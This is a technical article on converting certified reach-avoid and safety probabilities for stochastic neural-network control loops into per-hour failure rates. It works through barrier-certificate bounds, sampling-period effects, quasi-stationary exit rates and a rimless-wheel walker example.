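# Converting finite-horizon reach-avoid probabilities into per-hour failure rates

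## What a finite-horizon guarantee says and what a failure rate says

A neural network controller reads measurements from a machine and computes the commands that steer it, such as the rotor thrust of a quadcopter or the steering angle of a car. Wind, sensor noise and other disturbances affect the machine randomly, so engineers describe its safety with probabilities. Tools from formal verification, the field that proves properties of systems mathematically, can compute or bound these probabilities. A typical result is that, with probability at least 0.99, the system reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states for 100 steps. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), for example, trains a controller together with a second network that serves as the proof that the controller meets a success probability the designer fixed in advance.

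Safety engineers instead set targets for the number of failures per hour of operation, or for how often a function fails when it is needed. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the customary requirement for life-critical systems as a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. Comparing a guarantee of 0.99 over 100 steps with this target requires facts about the system and its use that the guarantee does not include. Finding those facts starts with exact definitions of both kinds of number.

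### The sampled closed loop

A digital controller works in steps. At step k it reads the state x(k) of the plant (the control engineer's word for the machine under control), computes a command π(x(k)), and holds that command until the next step. A random disturbance w(k) acts in the meantime, and the state moves to

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k)), w(k)).

The plant and controller together form the closed loop. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) uses this model and assumes that the disturbances are independent from step to step and all follow one distribution. The closed loop then has the Markov property, meaning that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. A controller with memory, such as a recurrent network, breaks this property, and so does a gust of wind that lasts for several steps. The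 modeller can restore it by including the memory or the gust in the state.

A one-dimensional example makes this concrete:

x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + 0.1w(k),

where w(k) is a standard normal random number, independent at each step. The state is unsafe when |x| ≥ 1, the loop starts somewhere in |x| ≤ 0.57, and it takes one step every 0.1 seconds. Each step shrinks the deviation from zero by a tenth and adds a random kick with a standard deviation of 0.1.

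The factor 0.9 in the equation already includes the controller. Suppose that the plant alone obeys x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k) + 0.1w(k), so that any deviation grows by 10% per step, and that the controller applies u = −0.2x. The closed loop is then the one above. A network with two rectified linear units can compute −0.2x exactly, so the example is a neural control loop, though a trivial one. It is simple enough that anyone can calculate its failure probabilities and compare them with a certified bound. All figures for this system are original calculations, not results from the literature.

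### The reach-avoid probability and its worst case

The reach-avoid probability is the probability that the state reaches a goal set, within the horizon if there is one, without first entering an unsafe set. A window is one run of N steps, where N is the horizon. Under a guarantee, the reach-avoid probability is at least p from every state in a starting set X0. Mazouz and colleagues write this using the infimum of the probability over X0, in effect its lowest value there. The guarantee therefore averages over disturbances and takes the worst case over starting states.

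Xue and Ong (2026), in *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, distinguish this uniform guarantee from a pointwise one, which holds from a single initial state. One reason to want the uniform kind is that, because of sensor noise, an operator rarely knows the initial state exactly. The starting state can also greatly affect the risk. In the example, the probability of landing in the unsafe set after one step is about 1.5 × 10⁻²³ from x = 0 and about 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ from x = 0.57. The risk is highest from the edge of the starting set, over any number of steps, so a bound that holds there holds for all |x| ≤ 0.57.

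Some verification methods average over starting states instead. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) concerns a network that imitates nonlinear model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every step. Its verification procedure draws starting states from a probability distribution and bounds the probability that a run from a random start is safe. This average can be 0.99 even if the system always fails from one start in a hundred. If the machine in service starts from those states more often than it would under the sampling distribution, the average is a poor guide to its safety.

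Many guarantees have no goal and concern only the safety probability, which is the probability that the state stays out of the unsafe set for all N steps. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) defines it alongside the reach-avoid probability. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses the N-step version for a bounded safe set and a set of initial states, which fits the example. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) uses the complement, the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps. The mathematics is nearly the same with or without a goal. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026) obtains pure safety from the reach-avoid problem by taking the safe set as the goal and requiring the state to be there at the end of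 the horizon.

The guarantee stops at N steps because a normally distributed disturbance is unbounded. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) states that under such noise, the state eventually leaves the safe set with probability 1. The example's safety probability over an infinite horizon is therefore zero, so only a finite horizon can have a positive safety probability to certify.

### Three ways for a window to end

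When the specification includes a goal, a window can end in three ways: the state reaches the goal, it enters the unsafe set, or time runs out while it is still safe but short of the goal. A guarantee of p is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal. The remaining 1 − p therefore covers both unsafe entries and time-outs, and the guarantee does not specify the split between them.

The merger is visible in the recursion from which Mazouz and colleagues derive their bounds. Let V_k(x) be the probability of success from state x with k steps left. Then:

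- V_k(x) = 1 if x is in the goal set;
- V_k(x) = 0 if x is unsafe;
- V_k(x) = 0 if x is neither and k = 0, because no time remains;
- otherwise, V_k(x) is the expected value of V_{k−1} at the next state.

A finite-horizon reach-avoid probability counts both a crash and a late arrival as zero. Crashes and failures to arrive are also grouped together when there is no time limit. Xue and Ong define a hitting time as the step at which the state safely reaches the goal, and set it to infinity both when the state leaves the safe set first and when it stays safe forever without arriving. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* even labels every run that misses the time limit "unsafe".

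A reach-avoid probability does not separate entering the unsafe set from running out of time. For example, two hypothetical controllers could both have a reach-avoid probability of 99.0%, while controller A enters the unsafe set in 0.1% of windows and runs out of time in 0.9%, and controller B enters the unsafe set in 0.9% and runs out of time in 0.1%. B would then enter the unsafe set nine times as often as A. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (Schmid, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40% success rate for steering a simulated quadcopter through a labyrinth. That figure alone does not show how many of the other 60% of flights touched a wall and how many ran out of time.

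Therefore 1 − p is a valid, though perhaps loose, upper bound on the probability of an unsafe entry. Whether a time-out counts as a failure depends on the machine. An emergency brake has failed if it doesn't stop the car in time, but a delivery drone that takes eleven seconds instead of ten probably hasn't. Under pure safety, as in the example, this question doesn't arise, because a window that ends with the state still safe is a success, and 1 − p bounds only the probability of an unsafe entry.

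### Per demand, per hour, and the hazard rate

Engineers use "failure rate" for several quantities. One is the failure probability per demand, which is the probability that a function fails when it is needed. If each demand corresponds to one window that begins in X0, then 1 − p bounds this probability without any conversion.

The expected number of failures per hour is an average count for a system that can fail, return to service and fail again. *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this the "rate of occurrence of failures" and defines it as the time derivative of the expected number of failures so far.

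The hazard rate concerns only the first failure. It is the rate at which systems that have survived until time t fail at t. IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives it as h(t) = f(t)/[1 − F(t)], where F(t) is the probability of failure by time t and f(t) is its density. The probability of surviving to time t is then exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the integral of the hazard rate from zero to t. NIST compares the hazard rate to a speedometer reading, since both can change from one instant to the next, and reserves the term for items that leave service when they fail. The hazard rate is the natural measure for a drone that breaks on impact, but the expected count is better for a loop that drifts out of tolerance and recovers.

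These quantities nearly coincide when failures are rare. Suppose that a system runs n windows per hour and that each window fails with probability q, independently of the others. The expected number of failures per hour is nq. The probability of at least one failure in the hour is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, and the average hazard rate is −n ln(1 − q) per hour. For n = 360 the values are:

| Failure probability per window | Expected failures per hour | Probability of at least one failure in an hour | Average hazard rate per hour |
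|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.973 | 3.618 |
| 0.001 | 0.36 | 0.302 | 0.360 |
| 0.0001 | 0.036 | 0.0354 | 0.0360 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00036 | 0.00036 | 0.00036 |

The hazard rate and the expected count stay close throughout, because they differ noticeably only when a single window is likely to fail. The probability of at least one failure falls noticeably below the count at much lower failure rates. It cannot exceed 1, while the count can, and for small counts the relative gap is about half the count. At the levels Butler and Finelli discuss, 10⁻⁷ and below, the difference is negligible. At 3.6 failures per hour it is large, and anyone reporting "the failure rate" has to specify which quantity they mean.

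Butler and Finelli make the same conversion for software that runs in a loop. If each input causes a failure with probability p, and the program receives K inputs per unit of time, the probability of failure by time t is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), or approximately 1 − e^(−Ktp). They require p to stay constant over time. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* applies the same algebra to a window of H steps. If the probability of leaving the safe set in one step is at most r from every safe state, the system stays in the set for all H steps with probability at least (1 − r)^H.

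In a feedback loop, the failure probability per step depends on the state, so treating it as constant is a convenient simplification. In the example, it ranges from 1.5 × 10⁻²³ at x = 0 to almost 0.16 just below x = 1. The hazard rate at a given time is the average of this probability over the possible states of a system that has not yet failed.

### The naive conversion

Suppose a verification tool has proved a success probability of at least 0.99 over 100 steps for the example. At ten steps per second, a window lasts 10 seconds and an hour holds 360 windows. Each window has a failure probability of up to 0.01, so the expected number of failures per hour could be as high as 360 × 0.01 = 3.6. The guaranteed probability of an hour without failure is 0.99³⁶⁰, or about 0.027.

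Butler and Finelli call anything above 10⁻³ failures per hour "low reliability", and the bound of 3.6 failures per hour is 3,600 times that limit. The loop may fail far less often than the bound, since a true failure probability of one in a billion per window would satisfy the same guarantee. But someone who has only the guarantee cannot claim a failure probability below 0.027 per window.

If the probability of surviving the first 10 seconds is at least 0.99, then the average hazard rate over those 10 seconds is at most −ln(0.99)/10 per second, or 3.62 per hour. This holds from any state in the starting set and needs no further assumptions, but applying the rate beyond the first 10 seconds does. Similarly, a car that covers 100 metres in its first 10 seconds has averaged 36 kilometres per hour, but we can't infer from that how far it will get in an hour.

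### What a step is worth in seconds

The arithmetic above used the sampling period, the 0.1 seconds between steps, which the sentence "0.99 over 100 steps" does not mention. Butler and Finelli put the usual iteration rates of real-time software at 10 to 100 cycles per second. Here is the same sentence at several rates:

| Steps per second | Length of 100 steps | Windows per hour | Expected failures per hour, at most | One-hour survival, at least |
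|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 s | 36 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 10 s | 360 | 3.6 | 0.027 |
| 50 | 2 s | 1,800 | 18 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 1 s | 3,600 | 36 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

At 50 steps per second, the bound permits 18 failures per hour, five times as many as at 10 steps per second. A step count therefore has no meaning as a safety claim without the sampling period. The model also depends on the period, and the coefficients 0.9 and 0.1 are for steps of 0.1 seconds. If the same continuous motion is sampled 50 times per second, the equation becomes roughly x(k+1) = 0.979x(k) + 0.047w(k), and a proof for the old coefficients does not carry over.

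A discrete-time guarantee also covers only the sampling instants. The state may enter the unsafe set and return between two samples, and the proof would still be correct. *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014) closes this gap with a margin. If the state never moves faster than some speed M, it is enough to keep every sample at least M times the sampling interval from the boundary. Schmid and colleagues prove a similar lemma for their quadcopter. Their margin protects the limits on height, velocity and attitude, but not the horizontal position, which is the only one of these that the noise in their model affects directly.

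The restriction is needed because continuous random noise puts no limit on speed over short intervals, so no fixed margin can be certain to suffice. If the state in the example moves continuously under such noise and two consecutive samples are both 0.95, the probability that it passed 1 between these two safe readings is about 0.6. In continuous-time formulations such as Hoshino and Nakahira's, the horizon is in seconds and the guarantee covers the whole path. This removes both problems from the guarantee as stated, but a digital controller that implements the result still acts in steps.

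### What the multiplication assumed

Multiplying by 360 assumed a reset, meaning that the system returns to the starting set before each new window, but the guarantee does not ensure this. In the example, a window may end safely at x = 0.8, outside |x| ≤ 0.57, and the bound of 0.99 does not apply to a window that begins there. Raising 0.99 to the 360th power also assumed that the windows are independent, so that surviving one leaves the bound for the next unchanged. The count of 360 assumed continuous exposure, meaning that the loop runs for the whole hour. For a function that runs for one window per hour, the same guarantee bounds the expected number of failures at 0.01 per hour instead of 3.6.

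## Why certified bounds weaken as the horizon grows

The example's guarantee of 0.99 over 100 steps has so far been an assumption. A short proof can replace that assumption, and it also shows why the same method gives a weaker bound for 1,000 steps and no useful bound for 20,000. The bound weakens partly because a loop that runs longer actually has more chances to fail, and partly because of how the proof adds up risk.

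### The conditions on a certificate

The proof uses a certificate, which control engineers also call a stochastic barrier function. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state, low where the system is far from danger and high where it is close. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, require four conditions to hold for some constants γ ≥ 0 and β ≥ 0:

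- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x;
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state;
- B(x) ≤ γ for every state in the starting set X0;
- from every safe state x, the expected value of B at the next step is at most B(x) + β.

The initial term γ limits how dangerous a starting state can be, and the per-step term β limits how much the danger can grow, on average, in one step. Each of the four conditions concerns a single state or step, so a tool can check them without following the system over time.

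Finding a good B is harder than checking one. Many tools search for B among polynomials. Mathiesen and colleagues instead train a neural network as B, then divide the state space into small regions and bound the network by linear functions on each. For a model of a moving vehicle, a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons certified a safety probability of 87%. The polynomial method either certified 0% or exceeded the available computing resources.

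The running example is simple enough for a certificate found by hand:

B(x) = exp(8(x² − 1)).

This function is positive everywhere, equals 1 at |x| = 1 and is larger beyond. On the starting set it is largest at the edge, |x| = 0.57, so γ = exp(8(0.57² − 1)) ≈ 0.0045. For β we need the expected value of B after one step. The next state is normally distributed with mean 0.9x and standard deviation 0.1, and the standard formula for the expectation of an exponential of a squared normal variable gives

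E[B(next state)] = exp(8 × 0.81x²/0.84 − 8)/√0.84 ≈ 1.091 exp(7.714x² − 8),

where 0.84 is 1 − 2 × 8 × 0.1². Subtracting B(x) leaves the expected rise from x. The rise is largest at |x| ≈ 0.42, where it is about 5.2 × 10⁻⁵, and this is β.

### The linear bound

Two ideas from probability theory, supermartingales and Ville's inequality, turn these constants into a failure probability. A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value. The usual example is a gambler's fortune in a casino. Ville's inequality applies to supermartingales that never go below zero. If such a sequence starts at m, the probability that it ever exceeds a level a is at most m/a. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (Fochesato, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states both the definition and the inequality.

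A gambler who starts with one coin, cannot borrow, and plays a game with no advantage to the player has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100 coins, whatever the betting strategy. If the gambler stopped on reaching 100 coins and the chance of getting there were above 1%, the expected final fortune would be more than one coin, which is impossible in such a game. This bound covers the whole run, not just its end. Safety requires this because a state can enter the unsafe set and leave it again before the window closes.

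The certificate's value along a run is not quite a supermartingale, since its expectation may rise by β at each step. A sequence with this relaxed property is a c-martingale, where c is the permitted rise. Adding an allowance for the rises still to come turns it into a supermartingale:

M(k) = B(x(k)) + β(N − k).

Let M stay constant from the moment the state first becomes unsafe. The argument then runs as follows:

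1. While the system is safe, the expected value of B rises by at most β per step and the allowance falls by exactly β, so the expected value of M does not rise. After a failure, M does not change at all. M is therefore a supermartingale.
2. M is never negative, because B ≥ 0 and k never exceeds N.
3. If the system fails within N steps, M is at least 1 at that moment, because B ≥ 1 on the unsafe set.
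4. At the start, M is at most γ + βN.

By Ville's inequality, the probability of failure within N steps is at most γ + βN.

In the example, the bound on the failure probability over 100 steps is 0.0045 + 100 × 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0097, so the probability of staying safe is at least 0.990. This proves the guarantee we supposed earlier. The bound rises to 0.056 for 1,000 steps and reaches 1 after about 19,300 steps, or 32 minutes. It then guarantees nothing, because any system's failure probability is at most 1.

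### Sources of slack

The bound is usually well above the true failure probability. Some of the gap comes from Ville's inequality, which counts every failure as if B were exactly 1. In the example, when a step from x = 0.9 ends in the unsafe set, B is about 2.5 on average.

The initial term, γ, also overstates the risk for most starts. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, note that B(x(0)) can replace γ when the initial state is known exactly. At x = 0, B is only 0.0003, so this replacement lowers the 100-step bound from 0.0097 to 0.0055.

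Over long horizons the per-step term matters far more. β is the largest expected rise in B anywhere in the safe set, and the bound adds it at every step, wherever the state is. In the example, B is expected to rise only where |x| is below about 0.55. Further out, the controller pulls the state back strongly enough that B is expected to fall. The linear bound doesn't account for these falls, though at x = 0.9 the expected fall is 0.029, about 570 times β.

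A comparison with the exact calculation shows how this loss arises. Let F_k(x) be the probability of failure from state x with k steps left. It follows a recursion similar to the one for the reach-avoid probability. The recursion starts from F_0, which is 1 on the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere, and each round takes the expected value of the previous function at the next state. This method of working backwards from the last step, called dynamic programming, gives the exact answer but requires computing a new function over infinitely many states at every step.

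Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, interpret certificates as an approximation to this recursion that takes less computation. The method replaces F_0 with B, which is valid because B is at least as large everywhere. It then uses the upper bound B + β instead of computing an expectation at each state. One round gives F_1 ≤ B + β, the next gives F_2 ≤ B + 2β, and N rounds give F_N ≤ B + βN, which is the same linear bound derived without martingales.

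Good certificates rise gradually towards the boundary of the safe set. Compared with using F_0 itself as the certificate, this makes γ larger but β much smaller. F_0 makes γ zero, but its β is the highest one-step failure probability in the safe set, which occurs at the edge. In the running example, that probability is 0.159, and the bound becomes vacuous after seven steps.

Laurenti and Lahijanian measure this effect on a random walk with steps of standard deviation 0.1, which starts within 0.25 of zero and must stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. With F_0 as the certificate, β is one half and the certified safety probability is zero. A fourth-degree polynomial gives a certified probability of 0.8275. They also divide the safe set into small cells and compute the recursion numerically, always rounding conservatively. Cells of width 0.1 give 0.756, which is worse than the polynomial, but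 cells of width 0.02 give 0.975.

The cell method provably converges to the true probability as the cells shrink. Certificates have no such guarantee in general, because β is a single constant for the whole safe set, so a weak certified bound is poor evidence that the system is unsafe. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so for many systems a certificate is the only computationally feasible option.

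### A bound that never reaches 1

The linear bound has another defect, which is easier to repair. It adds β for every step of the window, including steps after the system has failed. Only the first failure counts, so the risk at each step should apply only to runs that are still safe.

Harold Kushner, whose 1967 book *Stochastic Stability and Control* is the origin of much of this theory, studied a condition that makes the correction possible. From every safe state, it requires

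E[B(next state)] ≤ B(x)/α + β, with α ≥ 1.

Setting α = 1 gives the earlier condition. A larger α demands more where B is large, which is where the example's expected value falls anyway. If β ≤ 1 − 1/α, the probability of failure within N steps is at most

1 − (1 − γ)(1 − β)^N.

This geometric bound stays below 1 for every N, provided that γ and β are below 1.

The proof follows the same pattern as before. Since 1/α ≤ 1 − β and B is not negative, the condition implies that E[B(next state)] ≤ (1 − β)B(x) + β. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

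1 − E[B(next state)] ≥ (1 − β)(1 − B(x)).

In words, the margin 1 − B loses at most a fraction β of its size per step, on average. Now define

W(k) = 1 − (1 − B(x(k)))(1 − β)^(N−k),

and again hold it constant from the first unsafe state onwards. At a safe state, the inequality for the margin shows that the expected value of W(k+1) is at most

1 − (1 − β)(1 − B(x(k)))(1 − β)^(N−k−1),

which is W(k). So W is a supermartingale. It is never negative, because 1 − B is at most 1, and it is at least 1 on the unsafe set, because 1 − B is zero or negative there. Its starting value is at most 1 − (1 − γ)(1 − β)^N, and Ville's inequality completes the proof.

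The certificate for the example satisfies the stronger condition with α = 1/(1 − β), if β increases by about 0.1%. The bounds are then:

| Running time | Steps | Linear bound on failure | Geometric bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.0097 | 0.0096 |
| 1 minute | 600 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 30 minutes | 18,000 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | empty | 0.84 |
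| 3 hours | 108,000 | empty | 0.996 |

The linear and geometric bounds are nearly equal over short windows. After an hour, the geometric bound still guarantees a 16% chance of survival, while the linear bound guarantees nothing. After three hours, the geometric bound guarantees only 0.4%. It never reaches zero, but a value this low can't support a claim that the machine is safe.

Santoyo and colleagues also give a formula for β > 1 − 1/α, when the certificate contracts too weakly for the geometric bound. The failure probability is then at most

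γα^(−N) + β(1 − α^(−N))/(1 − 1/α).

As N grows, this bound approaches β/(1 − 1/α), which is above 1, so it eventually gives no information. This happens later than with the linear bound because each term it adds is smaller than the last by a factor of α. As α approaches 1, it becomes the linear bound γ + βN, and at β = 1 − 1/α it equals the geometric bound. Contraction beyond that point does not improve the bound further. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, show that a certificate with β < 1 − 1/α yields the same bound as it would with α = 1/(1 − β).

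These discrete-time formulas agree with the restatement of Kushner's theorem in *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (Xue, 2024). The continuous-time bound in Santoyo and colleagues' paper is valid but looser than it needs to be. Its condition limits the expected rate of change of B to −αB + β, with β ≥ α in this case. The same proof in continuous time gives a bound over a time T of γe^(−αT) + (β/α)(1 − e^(−αT)), but the printed formula has e^(−βT) in both places. Since β is at least α, the printed formula puts more weight on β/α, the larger of γ and β/α.

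### From Kushner to the conditions of 2025

Barrier certificates were first used in safety verification to give guarantees for all time. Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas (2007) required B to be a supermartingale. In the present notation, this means that β is zero and the failure probability is at most γ, however long the system runs. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*, call this requirement often overly restrictive and cite Kushner's result that no such supermartingale exists on a bounded set where the noise never vanishes.

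In 2012, Jacob Steinhardt and Russ Tedrake moved from infinite-horizon to finite-horizon guarantees. Drawing on Kushner's work, they let the expected value of B rise by a constant at each step, which made certificates available for many more systems but added the term βN to the bound. Their certificates were exponentials, like the one in the example. Santoyo and colleagues later returned to Kushner's state-dependent condition and combined it with polynomial certificates. The resulting bounds are never worse than those from the c-martingale condition, and Santoyo and colleagues found that they were better in many cases, especially when the noise was strong.

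Chen and colleagues later obtained tighter bounds by relaxing the existing conditions at unsafe states, which they argue are stricter than necessary. They prove Kushner's bounds by backward induction on the exact recursion. The true failure probability at an unsafe state is 1, so the induction only requires the upper bound there to stay at or above 1. This requirement is the only reason for the separate cases of β above and below 1 − 1/α.

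The method also extends to problems with a goal. A c-martingale certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of entering an unsafe state, whereas a reach-avoid guarantee needs a lower bound on the probability of success, so the approximation must underestimate the probability rather than overestimate it.

*Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) gives upper bounds on the safety probability, which help explain weak guarantees. If a certificate proves only that a system is safe with probability at least 0.4, the system may be unsafe or the certificate may be too conservative. An upper bound of 0.5 would show that the system itself has at least a 0.5 probability of becoming unsafe. An earlier theorem of Xue's also gave upper bounds, but only for functions with a finite maximum, which excludes many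 polynomials when the state space is unbounded.

The new conditions remove this restriction. One test case is a random walk whose steps are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. It starts at −0.9 and must not rise above zero for ten steps. A polynomial of degree 14 gives an upper bound of 0.514 on the safety probability, which simulation estimates at 0.479. A polynomial of degree 2 gives only the trivial bound of 1.

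For continuous-time systems with a goal, Xue and colleagues prove lower bounds on the reach-avoid probability that rise as the horizon grows. This is consistent with the weakening described above, because a run that reaches its goal counts as a success and cannot fail afterwards, so extra time cannot lower the probability of success. Bounds weaken with the horizon when they guarantee the safety of systems that keep running, which are the systems for which engineers set hourly targets.

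### Only the per-step term is a rate

The geometric bound guarantees a survival probability of at least (1 − γ)(1 − β)^N over N steps. The factor 1 − γ appears once, however long the system runs, while 1 − β appears once per step. If the exit rate, the long-run probability per step of entering the unsafe set while still safe, were much above β, survival would eventually fall below this bound. More exactly, the hazard rate is at most −ln(1 − β) per step, which is nearly β when β is small. For the example, this gives 36,000 × 5.2 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1.9 per hour.

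The naive conversion gave 3.6 failures per hour. Using the certified figure of 0.0097 instead of 0.01 lowers this to 3.5. Of that, 1.6 comes from counting γ 360 times, even though a loop that runs without interruption starts only once. For the probability of surviving one hour, the naive method gave 0.027 and had to assume reset and independence. The geometric bound gives 0.16 without either assumption.

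Anyone who publishes only the sum γ + βN makes this calculation impossible for others. To see how much the sum can hide, replace the 8 in the example's certificate with another constant λ:

| λ | γ | β | 100-step bound | β per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0.0063 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0118 | 2.0 |
| 8.0 | 0.0045 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0097 | 1.9 |
| 8.5 | 0.0032 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0119 | 3.1 |
| 8.8 | 0.0026 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.031 | 10.2 |

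The certificates with λ = 7.5 and λ = 8.5 have almost the same 100-step bound, but their hourly rates are 2.0 and 3.1. All four certificates describe the same loop with the same controller, so the differences come entirely from the proof.

The choice of certificate therefore depends on what the tool minimises. Laurenti and Lahijanian formulate the search as minimising γ + βN, which suits a fixed window. Santoyo and colleagues minimise γ + β as a heuristic to keep the computation tractable. Minimising γ + β gives one start the same weight as one step. In the family above, it would select a λ of about 8.8, with an hourly rate five times that of λ = 8. An engineer with an hourly target would do better to minimise β and accept a somewhat larger γ.

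A reader who knows only that γ + 100β = 0.01 can infer that β is at most 10⁻⁴, which at ten steps per second allows any rate up to 3.6 per hour. With γ and β reported separately, the reader can calculate the certified rate directly, although it is still an upper limit, higher than the loop's true exit rate.

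## The failure rate the system actually has

If noise can push a loop out of its safe set, its failure probability at first grows almost in proportion to running time, regardless of the method used to bound it. But the slope of the bound γ + βN depends on the certificate and can be much steeper than the true growth. In the running example, two valid certificates give hourly rates that differ by a factor of almost 200, and both exceed the true rate.

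### Survival decays geometrically

For simplicity, we assume that the loop has finitely many states, and we stop it when it enters the unsafe set. The probabilities of moving from one safe state to another form a matrix. Each row corresponds to a safe state and sums to 1 minus the probability of failing on the next step from that state. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, called the principal eigenvalue ρ, is the long-run probability that a loop that has stayed safe so far will stay safe for one more step.

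The system has a quasi-stationary distribution over its safe states. If the state follows this distribution now, the system survives the next step with probability ρ, and if it survives, its state follows the same distribution again. *Quasistationary Distributions and Ergodic Control Problems* (Budhiraja, Dupuis and colleagues, 2021) studies these distributions for systems that move continuously under noise. In a bounded region with a smooth boundary and noise in every direction, exactly one such distribution exists, but an unbounded region can have many. The running example moves in discrete steps, but it also has exactly one, because its safe set is bounded and a single step can carry the state anywhere in it.

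A system that starts from the quasi-stationary distribution survives N steps with probability ρᴺ. Its exit rate is 1 − ρ per step, and its mean first-passage time, the average number of steps until failure, is 1/(1 − ρ). Saglam and Byl (2018), in *First Passage Value*, point out that individual runs vary widely around this mean. When ρ is close to 1, the standard deviation almost equals the mean. About 37% of runs last longer than the mean, and about 10% end within the first tenth of it.

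From a fixed starting state x, the survival probability after N steps approaches C(x)ρᴺ. The factor C(x) is low for states near the unsafe set and can be slightly above 1 for the safest states. Budhiraja and colleagues give the continuous-time version of this result, in which C is the eigenfunction of the principal eigenvalue.

The failure probability is therefore about 1 − C(x)ρᴺ. If C(x) is close to 1 and N(1 − ρ) is small, this is approximately

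(1 − C(x)) + N(1 − ρ).

The certified bound γ + βN has the same form, with γ in place of 1 − C(x) and β in place of the exit rate. The failure probability therefore does grow almost linearly while N(1 − ρ) is small. If the system starts in the quasi-stationary distribution, the straight line exceeds the failure probability by about 5% when N(1 − ρ) is 0.1 and by 58% when it is 1, just as an expected count exceeds the probability of at least one failure.

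### How fast a system forgets its start

Each of the matrix's other eigenvalues adds a term to the survival probability that shrinks by its own factor at every step. If these eigenvalues are all well below ρ, their terms soon become negligible. The starting state x then affects the survival probability only through the constant C(x), and the hazard rate is the same from every start.

In the running example, the next eigenvalue is at most 0.9, so the starting state's influence at least halves every seven steps, or 0.7 seconds. After one window of 100 steps, less than 0.003% of it is left. The mean time to failure is more than two hours, so in almost every run the starting state's influence becomes negligible long before the system fails.

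Saglam and Byl measure this separation by dividing 1 − ρ by 1 − |λ|, where λ is the next eigenvalue. A value near zero means that the effect of the starting state fades quickly compared with the system's lifetime. In one of their examples, which lacks this separation, a traveller moves at random between eight European cities until reaching Istanbul, with larger cities more likely as the next stop. Here ρ is 0.866, the next eigenvalue is 0.636 and the ratio is 0.37. The mean time to reach Istanbul is 7.5 days overall, but 1.3 days from Athens and 10.7 from Madrid, so a single figure describes the journey poorly.

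The separation can also break down in systems that rarely fail. In *Spectral theory for random Poincaré maps*, Baudel and Berglund (2016) consider systems with several stable periodic orbits, where weak noise occasionally moves the system from one orbit to another. With N such orbits, exactly N eigenvalues lie exponentially close to 1, and the transitions between orbits happen on N − 1 very different timescales.

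Using the long-run exit rate in a safety claim can be dangerous. Suppose a loop can settle near either of two operating points, A and B, and drifts from A to B about once a year. It fails once per 1,000 hours near A and once per hour near B. Runs that start near B soon fail, so the long-run exit rate is close to the rate at A. Applying that rate to a machine that starts near B would understate its risk by a factor of about 1,000.

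### A wheel that rolls for about 100 hours

*Metastable Walking Machines* (Byl and Tedrake, 2009) calculates these quantities for simple walkers. Its simplest model is the rimless wheel, a point mass at the centre of equally spaced, massless spokes. The wheel rolls downhill from spoke to spoke, gaining energy from the slope and losing some at each impact. On a constant slope of 8°, a wheel with eight one-metre spokes settles at 1.21 radians per second, measured when the supporting spoke is vertical.

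Byl and Tedrake then made the ground uneven by drawing a new slope at each impact from a nearly normal distribution with a mean of 8° and a standard deviation of 1.5°, cut off at 10° either side of the mean. The wheel fails when it is too slow to pass over the next spoke. They replaced the continuous speeds with 250 values, added one state for failure, and computed the next speed from each value under 601 possible slopes.

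Byl and Tedrake's matrix includes the failure state, which contributes an eigenvalue of 1, so ρ is the second-largest eigenvalue, 0.999998446. The exit rate is about 1.55 × 10⁻⁶ per step, and they report a mean of about 643,600 steps to failure. The third eigenvalue is about 0.5, so the influence of the initial speed roughly halves with each step, and the mean time to failure is nearly the same from every initial speed they considered.

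Converting this to hours requires a step time. At the wheel's steady speed, the equations of an inverted pendulum give about 0.56 seconds per step. By our calculation, the wheel therefore rolls for about 100 hours on average, with an exit rate of 0.01 per hour. It has a 10% chance of stopping within the first 10.5 hours.

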